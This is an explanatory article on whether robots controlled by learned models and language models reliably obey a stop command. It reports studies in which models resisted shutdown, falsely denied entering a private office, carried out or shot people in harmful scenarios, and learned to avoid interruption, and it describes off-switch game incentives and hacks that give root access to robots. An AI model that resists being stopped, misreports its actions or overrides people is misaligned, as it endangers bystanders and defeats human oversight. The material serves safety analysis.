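These clips are good evidence that a robot hit someone or fell, but poor evidence of whether anyone tried to stop it or whether the stop worked. A thumb press on a remote is nearly invisible, and if the robot keeps moving, the viewer can't tell whether nobody pressed the button, the signal was lost or the robot was still finishing its step. A robot that suddenly goes limp might have responded to a stop, run out of battery or broken down. As TechSpot points out, the H1 factory video is undated, and the cause of the incident remains unclear. There are also three different accounts of how the robot in that video stopped.

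Videos are also poor evidence of how often stops fail. People share clips of a robot throwing chopsticks, but not of a show where an operator pressed the button early and the robot stood still, so counting clips makes stops look worse than they are. But accidents in factories and homes may never become public, and a count of clips or accidents can't be turned into a rate without the total hours robots spend near people.

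To find out whether a stop worked, an investigator needs the robot's log, with the time of each command and the time the robot came to rest. In Xiangyang, the girl's family repeatedly asked for the operating logs, the operator's qualifications and training records, and any investigation report. More than nine months after the accident, 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026) reported that none of the parties had produced them. The museum told 胡 in September 2026 that it had settled with the parents, but declined to give details.

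## Will a robot run by a learned model accept being stopped?

A recognised "stop" can halt the robot through a separate circuit or program that bypasses the learned policy, or through an instruction that the policy itself has to carry out. The difference is like that between pulling a train's emergency brake and asking the driver to stop.

A stop that bypasses the policy works the same way whether the policy is working well or badly, because the halt doesn't use the policy's output. But it can't undo what the policy did beforehand. By the time someone presses the button, the policy may have moved the robot onto a staircase or bent it over a person in bed, where every kind of stop is risky. The policy may also have parked the robot with its button against a wall, where it is hard to reach. After a reset, the same policy runs again, with whatever fault led someone to stop the robot.

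People also need to know when something is wrong, and they learn some of this from the robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put Claude models from the AI company Anthropic in control of a simulated robot. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers built the scenarios to bring out failures, so this isn't the rate to expect in everyday use. Still, an owner who relies on a robot's account of what it did could miss a good reason to stop it.

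A stop given as an instruction depends on corrigibility, meaning that the AI system does not resist being corrected or shut down. A system that plans ahead may resist because it calculates that being stopped would keep it from its goal. A policy that copies recorded movements makes no such calculation, but it may keep moving because the recorded movements always continued.

### The off-switch game

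*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that plans. A human can press the robot's off switch, but the robot can disable the switch first. The robot aims to do what is good for the human, but it may be unsure whether a particular action would be good for them.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means leaving the switch working and letting the human decide. If the human knows exactly what the action is worth, the three options have these expected values:

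Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Switch off: 0

Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. This gives the robot its own incentive to keep the switch working. If the robot were certain that the action was good, the human could tell it nothing new and the incentive would disappear.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, the value of deferring becomes:

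0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) + 0.4 × (−10) × ε = 6 − 10ε

This is more than 2 only while ε is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot believes that the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − ε). A robot that leans towards acting defers only while ε is less than 1 − p. In other words, the human has to be less likely to make a mistake than the robot thinks its own plan is. A confident robot is therefore hard to stop:

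| Robot's confidence in the action | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time | Human error rate above which the robot ignores the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 7.5 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |

A robot can also have too little confidence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot has a strong incentive to defer but is too inefficient to be useful. If a home robot checked with its owner before lifting each plate, the owner would soon stop using it.

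A four-year-old who presses the button for fun is wrong most of the time. A robot that reasons as in the game would therefore learn to discount that child's presses, even when the child is frightened and has good reason to stop it. A maker that promises its robot will obey "anyone" can't make stopping depend on this calculation.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's choice as a message to the robot and shows that, in its model, the human has no incentive to lie. That seems reasonable for an owner alone with a robot, but much less so for a heckler at a show, who may want to spoil the performance.

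### If the robot's estimates are wrong

All of this assumes that the robot's probabilities are sensible. The researcher Ryan Carey objected in 2018 that a programming error in what the robot believes about human preferences can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose the designers of a kitchen robot forgot that water in a pan may be hot. The robot is 99 percent sure that carrying the pan past a child is fine, and it knows that the parent is wrong 5 percent of the time. When the parent shouts "stop", the robot can work out how likely the shout is to be a mistake:

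(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 0.84

The robot concludes that the parent is probably mistaken and keeps walking. Its arithmetic is correct, but the 99 percent figure came from the designers' omission, which the parent was trying to correct.

Designers could keep the robot from ever being so sure. If they capped its confidence at 90 percent, it would defer to anyone who is wrong less than 10 percent of the time, though it would also halt needlessly more often. But the cap is also part of the software that the designers may have got wrong. Carey favoured making shutdown depend on something simpler, such as one small module that engineers can verify. A read-only stop chip like the one Musk described would be such a module.

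Another approach is to reward the robot for shutting down. In their 2015 paper "Corrigibility", Nate Soares and colleagues found that the size of the reward causes problems. If finishing a task is worth 10 to the robot and being stopped is worth 5, it has a reason to keep people away from the stop button. If being stopped is worth 15, it has a reason to get itself stopped, perhaps by frightening someone. Setting both to 10 removes both incentives, but it also leaves the robot with no reason to report a broken button. None of the proposals Soares and colleagues examined met all of their requirements.

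Robots that learn from rewards can also learn to avoid being interrupted. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for fetching laundry through the kitchen and 8 for taking the hallway. For safety, the parents stop half of its kitchen trips, and it gets no reward for those. A learning method that averages the actual rewards values the kitchen route at 5, so the robot switches to the hallway, where nobody is watching.

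Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning methods avoid this. Q-learning, a common one, updates its estimates as if the robot will take the best available action next, even when a person makes it do something else. The kitchen route therefore keeps its value of 10, and the robot keeps using it and getting stopped. Other methods need only small changes to behave the same way. The result is a good answer to the narrow question of what a robot learns from interruptions, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot halts the first time someone says "stop". It also has little bearing on policies that learn by copying demonstrations, because those don't learn from rewards.

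### Robots that carry on out of habit

Vision-language-action models learn largely by copying, and recent tests suggest that habit is a more immediate problem than a calculated interest in staying on. *DeRail* (2026) examines how these models respond when their instructions change mid-task. In one experiment on simulated robot arms, the researchers replaced the instruction with "remain still" from the start. Five models still completed the original task, which they had never been told to do, in an average of 19 to 60 percent of runs, depending on the model. They mostly inferred a task from what was on the table. When the researchers instead kept the original instruction and replaced the camera images with a blank one, success fell below 2 percent for all five.

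The researchers then gave one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, 100 short training examples in which "remain still" meant no arm movement. They started it on ten tasks and switched the instruction to "remain still" at five different points in each, for a total of 50 runs. In every run, the hand ended up more than 10 centimetres from where it was when the instruction changed. On average, it travelled about 8 centimetres in the first 20 control steps and 41 centimetres in the first 100 steps, or about five seconds of the study's video.

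The likely cause is that in the recorded demonstrations used for training, a gripper close to a bowl nearly always goes on to pick it up. In another test, an arm that was already approaching a bowl was told to remain still, but it lifted the bowl in all 20 runs. When everything except the robot and the bowl was masked out of the model's input images, the arm still lifted the bowl in 17. When the images were frozen to show the arm back at its starting point, the arm never lifted the bowl, although it kept moving.

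This timing is bad for safety. The instruction has the least influence when the hand is closest to an object, and so perhaps closest to whatever it might hurt. *DeRail* offers a correction for switching between tasks. The software asks the policy what it would do under the new instruction and under the old one, and then exaggerates the difference:

corrected movement = new + w × (new − old)

In one set of simulated tests, this raised the success rate of a policy called π0.5 from 5.8 to 54.6 percent. To apply it to a stop, suppose the hand would move at 10 centimetres per second under the old instruction, and "remain still" slows it only to 6. With a weight of w = 1, the corrected speed is 2 centimetres per second. With w = 1.5 it is zero, and with w = 2 the hand moves backwards at 2 centimetres per second. Finding the right weight for every situation would be hard.

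The policy also doesn't need to produce the halt. When a robot switches from the bowl to the stove, only the policy can guide it there. But once the robot's software has recognised "stop", it can discard the policy's output and tell the arm to hold its position. A walking robot's balance controller would keep running. Asking the policy to produce the halt therefore adds a way to fail and gains very little.

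In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary policy begin a forbidden task in simulation, then switched mid-task to a version trained not to do it. Some of these versions never turned on a stove when they ran from the start, but turned it on in every run when they took over halfway. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding, which would count as a successful refusal in a test that measured only whether the task was completed.

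The researchers' own method trains the policy to keep the arm still and the gripper unchanged at every stage of the forbidden task. After a takeover, the trained policy finished that task in 1.3 percent of runs on average, compared with 99.7 percent for the original policy, and dropped nothing. It still completed 97 percent of permitted tasks in one group of tests and 93 percent in the other. When the researchers left permitted tasks out of the training, the policy completed none of them, because it had learned to hold still during any task.

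The holding examples covered the whole course of a task, including moments with an object in the gripper. The "remain still" examples in *DeRail* always had the gripper open, which may partly explain why they worked so much worse. The comparison is loose, though, because the policy trained by Liu, Wang and colleagues held still after recognising a forbidden task and never had to react to a person changing the instruction.

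A physical humanoid has done better with a spoken stop. In *VITA-E*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran two copies of the same model on a Fourier GR2 humanoid doing tabletop jobs such as picking up a can. One copy controlled the task while the other listened. When the listening copy heard a request to stop, it produced a halt marker, which made the software interrupt the first copy's stream of movements and send the robot a halt command. This worked in all 30 trials, but only after the researchers trained the model for it. The underlying model had never responded correctly to an emergency stop.

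| Test | How the stop arrives | Robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeRail* | As a new instruction to the moving policy | Simulated arm | Moved more than 10 cm in 50 of 50 runs |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | A policy trained to hold still takes over | Simulated arm | Finished the task in 1.3% of runs, with no drops |
| Liu, Fu and colleagues | A second copy of the model cuts off the first | Physical humanoid | Stopped in 30 of 30 trials |

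The humanoid's system lies between the two designs. The stop doesn't depend on the copy of the model that is moving the arm, which is probably why it works so well, but another copy has to recognize the request. Both copies can fail on the same input, much as two electrical contacts can fail together when they come loose from the same button. In 2 of 30 task-switching trials, the model treated a new command as conversation and answered it without switching tasks. If the same error occurred with a stop command, the robot could reply "okay, stopping" and keep moving.

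Thirty successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 percent. How quickly the robot stops matters as much as whether it stops. Its spoken replies during a task took 2.26 seconds on average, and if a halt took as long, a robot walking at 1 metre per second would travel more than two metres before stopping.

### Refusing a harmful order is a different test

A model might also stop on its own because it recognises that it is about to do harm. RoboHarm, a set of tests that the robot-evaluation group Robocurve published in September 2026, measures something close to this. Three AI systems controlled a real two-armed robot and received five hazardous instructions, 20 times each. One was to stab "the thing that's not the bread" in a scene with a loaf, a knife and a baby doll. The others were to heat a can of compressed air, put a screwdriver in a toaster, put a power bank in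 water, and pour containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup.

*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials. Claude Fable 5.1 made 20 of them, all on the doll task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused twice and completed 60 of its 100 trials. The third system, MolmoAct2, completed only 6, but it cannot refuse in words, and much of its poor performance came from clumsiness. The headline figure in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) applies only to GPT-6 Astra.

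RoboHarm measures whether a model refuses a harmful order, and nobody in these trials told the robot to stop. A robot can have one ability without the other. If it obeyed every order, it would stab the doll but would also halt when told to. A robot that refused to stab the doll might still ignore a stop command it considered mistaken. The RoboHarm results are therefore poor evidence about whether robots obey stop commands, though they do show how much a bystander may need one.

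In a larger follow-up, *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) ran six models through 864 trials on the physical robot. Only 12 of the 214 refusals on safety grounds came after the robot had started the task. In 11 of those 12, the clue that prompted the refusal was already legible in the first camera image. Models seem to check for harm at the start and rarely again. This matters for stopping because danger in a kitchen often arises after the task has started, for example when a child walks in.

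The follow-up also shows that a model's answers in conversation reveal little about how it behaves when controlling a robot. The six models refused 72 percent of the harmful requests in text, but only 18 percent when they steered the robot's grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the physical robot. Sometimes a model failed to recognise an object, as when GPT-6 Sol never identified the doll as a doll. In other cases it recognised the objects and carried on. Claude Fable 5.1 read the bleach and ammonia labels in 21 of 22 trials and still attempted to pour in 18 of those 21.

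*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) proposes that a model may attempt harmful instructions it would otherwise decline because of the software that connects it to a robot. This software typically runs in a loop and requests only the next movement on each pass. In such a loop, GPT-6 Astra received 15 harmful household instructions, such as putting a knife in a toy basket, and attempted all of them. It mentioned the harm in 3 of 464 passes. When Grover showed the same model the same starting images and first asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 and accepted all 15 harmless alternatives. The loop included an option to give up, but only for goals that the robot couldn't achieve.

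The same reasoning applies to stopping. If the loop has no point at which a person's "stop" can reach the model, it doesn't matter how readily the model would comply. The extra question takes one call to the model, and a maker could repeat it during the task. But Grover tested it only on images from before the first movement, so it is unknown how well it would work if a child walked into the room.

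The wording of instructions can also affect whether a language model accepts being shut down. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a robot dog controlled by a language model that sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown. It reports that explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it in simulation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined one of Palisade's earlier tests, which involved no robot. It traced Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main goal, and the resistance vanished once the instructions gave shutdown priority. This is reassuring about the model's motive, but misread priorities would not make a robot any easier for a person nearby to stop.

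Google DeepMind takes what it calls a layered approach to safety in its own robots. Conventional controllers at the bottom handle tasks such as avoiding collisions and limiting contact forces, and the model above them judges whether a task is safe in its context. The company's ASIMOV benchmark tests that judgement with questions about hazardous situations. A model that scores well can recognise a hazard when asked about it, but this is weak evidence that a robot would avoid the hazard, given how far refusal fell between text and robot control in RoboHarm. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether or how quickly a moving robot stops.

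Most of this evidence comes from arms fixed to a table. In tests of models up to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that general-purpose models could not control humanoids without a separately trained low-level policy. A humanoid may therefore have a language model choosing the task and a learned policy carrying it out. If "stop" goes to the language model, that model has to pass the command on, and the policy has to break off a movement it may tend to finish.

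### When stopping would let someone fall

The person who says "stop" has mostly been right so far, but may not always be. Suppose an elderly man slips in his kitchen and a humanoid catches him under the arms. His daughter comes in, sees the robot gripping him and shouts "stop!" If the robot cuts its power, it drops him and may fall on him. If it freezes with its power on, it keeps supporting him but also keeps squeezing, which is bad if its grip has hurt his ribs. Continuing to lower him to the floor might be best, but it would also look the most like disobedience.

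In the off-switch game, the robot would overrule the daughter. If it is 90 percent sure that holding on is right, and startled relatives are wrong 20 percent of the time, acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 7. If the 90 percent is accurate, overruling her is better for the father. But a robot that is crushing someone because it has misjudged the situation could be just as confident. The argument for letting robots overrule people in emergencies therefore depends on how well robots understand emergencies, and the current evidence is discouraging. In simulations by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, for example, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

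Models also differ widely in what they do to protect people without being told to. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) simulated an armed delivery robot that came across a man beating a warehouse worker. Google's Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. In another scene, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs and then carried on with the delivery. Three other models never shot anyone. The scenes are extreme and contain no stop command, but a buyer could hardly have predicted these differences from the robot's job of delivering a package.

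For robots in homes, a fixed rule seems safer than the robot's own judgement. "Stop" could always end the task and rule out any new movement or added force, but not mean "let go". A robot lifting a man would keep bearing his weight until someone told it to lower or release him. There is a precedent in the emergency-stop standard's allowance for magnetic chucks. The rule would sometimes give a worse result than a wise robot's judgement, but people could learn it in advance.

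A maker would have to test the rule one task at a time. Liu, Wang and colleagues did this on a small scale. Before training a policy to hold still, they used a scripted hold to check that holding was acceptable for that task, and they applied their method only where it was. Holding a wine bottle passes such a check easily, but holding a person by the ribs might not. If neither holding on nor letting go is safe, the robot probably shouldn't be lifting people yet. The robot would also need a way to release someone it is crushing, such as a red button that removes the force from its arms. The family would have to know beforehand that pressing the button makes the robot let go, and that saying the word does not.

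## Can an attacker or a software update disable the stop?

An overnight software update can change what a robot does when someone presses the red button or says "stop", so what a family knows about that response applies only to the software the robot is currently running. An intruder who gets into the robot's computer can change much more. Musk's idea of a read-only stop chip that nobody can update remotely addresses both dangers. How much it would help depends on what the chip contains and how the maker connects it to the rest of the robot.

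### What read-only code protects

Read-only memory protects the stop chip's instructions in a way ordinary software can't. An intruder who takes complete control of the robot's main computer can replace the learned policy, switch off the cameras and rewrite the balance controller, but can't change the instructions on the stop chip after it leaves the factory. Neither can a careless update, or a maker that wants to weaken the stop because false halts annoy customers.

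But the chip also needs to receive the command. If the microphone's signal passes through the main computer first, an intruder can replace it with silence, and the chip won't trigger a stop even though its code is working correctly. And if the maker keeps the threshold for recognising "stop" in rewritable memory, so that it can be adjusted later to reduce false halts, an update could set it so high that no shout would register.

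A microphone also gives anyone within earshot a way to attack the robot. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, describes a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in which a Unitree robot dog was made to attack a person just by talking to it. Read-only code doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because the attacker doesn't need to change the code.

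The chip's stop signal then has to reach the motors. If the chip sends "halt" as a message over the robot's internal network, the main computer may be able to block it or send a conflicting command a moment later. A separate wire from the chip to the safe-torque-off input of every motor drive is much harder to interfere with through software.

That wire can make a walking robot go limp, but it can't lower the robot gently. That takes a balance controller, a large program that the maker will want to keep improving. If the maker puts a copy in read-only memory, nobody can correct its faults. If the only copy is on the main computer, a gentle stop depends on software that an intruder may have changed.

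As a compromise, the chip could signal the balance controller to kneel when someone says "stop", then cut the torque three seconds later, whatever the controller has done. A robot working properly would be on its knees by then, but a hijacked one walking at 1 metre per second could travel another three metres before it collapsed. A properly wired read-only chip can limit how long a hijacked robot keeps moving, but it can't guarantee that the robot comes down gently.

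Read-only code also prevents the maker from fixing mistakes remotely. Suppose a maker has sold 100,000 robots when it learns that the word detector on the chip misses many children's voices. If replacing a chip costs $250, including a technician's visit, the recall would cost $25 million. It could also take months, during which families would be living with the faulty stop.

Read-only code can't be corrected later, which is a good reason to keep it very small. A timer that cuts the torque is simple enough for engineers to check every instruction, but a speech recogniser is too complex for that and will probably need corrections. The maker could leave the recogniser updatable and connect a red button directly to the chip, so that a bad update could disable the spoken stop but not the button.

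Another option is memory that a technician can rewrite only through a cable, after flipping a switch on the robot. This would rule out over-the-air updates, which Musk proposed doing in April 2022, and the maker could still change the stop without replacing chips. It would not meet his September version, in which nobody could change the stop.

### What researchers found in Unitree's robots

Security researchers have already taken complete control of humanoid robots. They call this root access, meaning the power to run any program and change any file on a computer. Two disclosures concern robots from Unitree, whose G1 appears in many of the stopping experiments:

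| | September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre | Olivier Laflamme |
| Models | G1 and H1 humanoids, Go2 and B2 robot dogs | G1 EDU humanoid |
| Access | Root, from Bluetooth range | Root on the computer that controls walking; one route starts from Bluetooth range |
| Unitree's response | Stopped replying to the researchers in July; public statement after the disclosure | Worked with the researcher and paid him a reward |
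| Fixes | "The majority" complete by 29 September, according to Unitree, with updates to follow | Cloud service corrected in July; new robot software on 1 September |
| Reported test of the emergency stop | None | None |

IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes the 2025 flaw as the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. The researchers warned that a hijacked robot could infect others nearby without anyone's help. Makris also said that an intruder could secretly block a robot's software updates, so a later fix might never reach the hijacked robots.

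*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) adds Unitree's R1 humanoid to the affected models and reports that all the robots shared the same encryption keys. Anyone who extracted the keys from one robot could therefore use them on the rest. The researchers nevertheless call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that security in other commercial robots is worrying. Their comparison isn't entirely convincing, though, because it credits the G1 with having no hardcoded secrets, while the same brief reports hardcoded keys.

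Unitree handled the 2026 disclosure much better. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme found the cooperation close to ideal. But when The Hacker News published *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), it could not confirm which software version fixed the flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree has since released version 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme has not checked the fix himself. Laflamme showed the attack spreading only between two robots in one room, so it is unclear how far it would spread in a warehouse.

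None of these accounts describes a test of the emergency stop. Paganini quotes Laflamme as saying that an intruder could "disable collision detection and other safety checks", but Laflamme's claim is about what is possible, and collision detection is a different function from a stop button. The disclosures show that outsiders could control the computer that makes a G1 walk, but not whether a person standing next to the robot could still stop it.

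Whether a stop can be disabled depends on the route it takes. In the Siemens engineers' work cell, the stop command went only as far as the G1's walking software, and someone with root access to the computer running that software might be able to block it. A circuit that cuts motor power directly would be much harder to block. A spoken stop could be especially exposed on a robot built like the G1. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, found that a single master program starts and supervises the services for movement, voice, networking and updates. An intruder who controlled that program could interfere with both the robot's ability to hear a command and its movement.

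More direct evidence comes from a four-legged robot, Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, which armed forces and security teams use. According to *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it and trigger its emergency stop. The notice lists no fix. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026) describes a related flaw that lets an attacker disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control, which would leave the operator unable to override the robot.

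### Stopping one robot or all of them

A maker can also build a stop that its own staff trigger from a distance, for one robot or for every robot it has sold. This helps when nobody is near the robot, or when the maker discovers that an update has made the whole fleet dangerous. But it gives the power to stop to different people:

| | Local stop | Maker's remote stop | Fleet-wide stop |
|---|---|---|---|
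| Who holds the power | People near the robot | The maker's staff, and anyone who steals their access | Whoever controls the maker's servers |
| Without a network | Works, if the maker has built it to | Fails, or the robot halts whenever the connection drops | Misses every robot that is offline |
| Harm from a false stop | One robot may fall or drop something | The same, and the person who triggered it may not see what happens | Many robots may fall or block the way at once |

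A remote stop is a weak defence against intruders because they can cut the robot's connection. The maker could design every robot to halt when it loses contact with the maker's servers, as a robot with a wireless stop button halts when it loses the button's signal, but a server fault would then halt the entire fleet.

Someone the owner has never heard of can also gain control of a robot's remote link. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) described a remote-access channel in an earlier Unitree robot. Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for an outside company's cloud service and used it to change programs on customers' machines. It added that its humanoids were unaffected.

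In another case, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that a researcher found he could use a digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum to send commands to others in the same cloud region. In 24 hours, he saw replies of the kind linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers. He took over only a second vacuum of his own, and the company has fixed the problem. But a similar flaw in a fleet-wide stop could let a stranger halt hundreds of thousands of robots.

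A false stop is mostly harmless for a vacuum cleaner, but it can be dangerous for a heavy machine in motion. Element Digital's *Brake Check* (2026) shows that any phone in Bluetooth range could apply the brakes, at any force, on trailers fitted with an Elecbrakes controller. Braking is normally the safe response, but a stranger who triggers it on a motorway can cause an accident. Elecbrakes released a fix after seven weeks, but owners have to install it themselves, and an older model still has no fix.

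Suppose a maker has 100,000 humanoids in homes, and 30 percent of them are on their feet when a false fleet-wide stop goes out. If the stop cuts the power, 30,000 robots collapse within a second or two. If 1 percent of those are close enough to hit someone, 300 people are in danger at once. If the robots instead freeze with their power on, nobody gets hurt immediately, but tens of thousands of them may be standing in doorways and on stairs with their batteries running down, and no maker has enough technicians to deal with that many.

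A remote stop can usually be slow, because the people who send it are rarely reacting to something as immediate as a robot's hand about to hit a child. The maker could let each robot put down what it is carrying, move off any stairs and kneel before losing power. It could also send the stop to a few hundred robots first and check the results, unless the danger is too urgent.

Restarting needs stricter rules than stopping. If a parent has pressed the red button, nobody at the manufacturer should be able to release it remotely. Musk's 2023 promise that Tesla would not override the user's decision seems to rule out remote release, but the robot's circuits would have to prevent it even if someone else gained control of Tesla's servers.

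### Keeping the stop working after an update

The most important defence is to keep the stop circuit separate from the networked computer. Factories need this separation too. The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (December 2026) reported a flaw affecting 26 products, only 13 of which had fixes. An emergency stop with its own safety relay can still cut the power when an intruder controls the machine's computer.

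Signed updates protect the software that does have to change. The maker uses a secret key to compute a signature for each update, and the robot checks the signature before installing it. If someone has altered even one character of the update, the check fails. The robot also has to reject old versions, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a genuine update with a known flaw. But a valid signature shows only that an update was signed with the maker's key, so it doesn't help if a thief has the key or the maker signs a bad update.

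Confirmed fixes are also less common for robots than for AI software. In a new database of publicly disclosed flaws, 127 of the 255 robot-specific entries (about 50 percent) have confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90 percent of those for AI software, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Some of the remaining robot flaws may also have been fixed, without confirmation.

A log of stop requests can reveal problems that these defences miss. For each request, it should record the time, the source (a button, a voice or the maker), the software version, and when the robot came to rest. The stop circuit should keep its own copy, since an intruder with root access could edit the one on the main computer. If a request appears in the circuit's copy but not in the main computer's, someone needs to investigate.

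Even a legitimate update can invalidate an earlier test. The robot in the stopping-distance example walked at 1 metre per second and travelled 0.30 metres before it stopped. If an update raises its speed to 1.3 metres per second, and its response time and braking stay the same, it travels 0.47 metres, even though the stop function hasn't changed. Updates that change how the robot carries a pan or places its feet can also affect whether it stays upright when it halts. A read-only chip doesn't avoid this problem, because updates can still invalidate tests of the whole robot, although tests of the chip alone remain valid.

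Retesting everything takes a long time. It takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure to support a failure rate below one in a thousand. At two minutes per attempt, ten robots would need ten hours. If the maker wants that assurance separately for 20 situations, such as stairs, heavy loads and slippery floors, the same robots would need more than eight days of nonstop testing, so a maker that sends out weekly updates could not finish testing one update before the next one.

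The maker can save time by showing that an update couldn't have affected certain results. This is difficult for a learned policy, because retraining can change all of its movements at once. Fixed limits outside the updated software make it easier. For example, if a separate monitor stops the robot whenever it exceeds 1 metre per second, an update to the policy can't raise the robot's top speed above that limit unnoticed.

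Retesting also delays security fixes, and each day of delay leaves robots open to a known attack. A separate stop circuit can shorten the delay. If a fix changes only the networking software and can't affect the stop circuit, the motor drives or the balance controller, the maker can reasonably release it after a short check. On a robot where one computer handles all of these functions, even an urgent fix to the Bluetooth software is a reason to test the stop again.

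## How can a promise to stop be checked?

When a maker retests a stop after an update, the results usually stay inside the company. A family deciding whether a robot may carry hot water past a four-year-old has to rely on whatever the maker chooses to show. That can be anything from a sentence in an interview to a certificate for the whole robot. The table ranks the evidence by how much it would tell that family, weakest first:

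| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The maker has committed itself in public | Whether the stop exists |
| Staged video | The robot stopped at least once | How many attempts it took, and what happens in worse conditions |
| Internal test, unpublished | The maker has looked for failures | What it found |
| Certificate for a part | The part meets a written standard | What the rest of the robot does with the part's signal |
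| Published test report | Results and conditions, as the maker reports them | Whether the maker left out bad results or difficult conditions |
| Independent test | What happened when an outsider chose the conditions | Untested conditions and later software |
| Certificate for the whole robot in a stated use | The complete robot meets a standard for that use | Other uses, and dangers missing from the standard |

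Staged videos are the evidence most buyers see. Koetsier (2026) points out in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do in ideal conditions, whereas rare and messy situations determine whether it is safe around people. A video would be more convincing if it were uncut and a visitor chose when to shout "stop". In the research Sárosi reviewed, people's trust in a robot and sense of safety also affect how safe it is in practice. A video can increase both without improving the stop mechanism, and a parent who trusts the mechanism may stand farther away.

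A certificate for a part ranks below a published test of the whole robot because the part may not be the weak point. Suppose a certified button and relay fail to send their signal once in a million presses, but the robot's walking software fails to halt once in 100. The complete stop then fails about once in 100, and a better button would barely change that. The maker could still truthfully advertise a certified emergency stop. The Siemens engineers' G1 work cell had the same weakness in its stop.

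Even a certificate for the whole robot is useful only to the extent that the robot's real use matches the certified one. The safety expert Jens Müller told Christa (2026), in *Wir haben die Roboter, aber noch nicht alle Spielregeln*, that a humanoid is not yet a finished automation solution, and that its usefulness depends on suitable applications and on fitting it into existing processes. Its safety depends on these things too. A robot that can safely move boxes behind a fence may be dangerous in a kitchen, even if the robot is unchanged.

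### What a thousand clean stops prove

Suppose that a stop fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, engineers look for the p at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A maker with 1,000 clean stops has therefore shown only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. A few failures raise the bound considerably:

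| Trials | Upper bound with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% | 28% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.06% |

A customer who shouts "stop" 20 times in a showroom and gets 20 halts has learned fairly little about the stop's reliability. A stop that failed once in 1,000 times would have only a 2 percent chance of failing at all in 20 tries. A single failure would be much more informative, so ordinary people can disprove an exaggerated claim about a stop with little effort, although they can't confirm a true one.

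The calculation also assumes that the maker reports every trial. A stop that fails one time in 100 has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 trials in a row. If the maker runs five such series, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one will have no failures, and the maker could publish only that one. Makers can avoid suspicion of selective reporting by announcing the number of trials beforehand and publishing all the results.

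Repeating nearly the same trial adds little evidence. Suppose a speech recogniser handles some accents perfectly and never understands others. If ten people with different accents each shout "stop" 100 times, the maker has 1,000 recordings but has tested only ten accents. Even if the recogniser understands all ten, that result is consistent with it failing on up to 26 percent of customers' accents.

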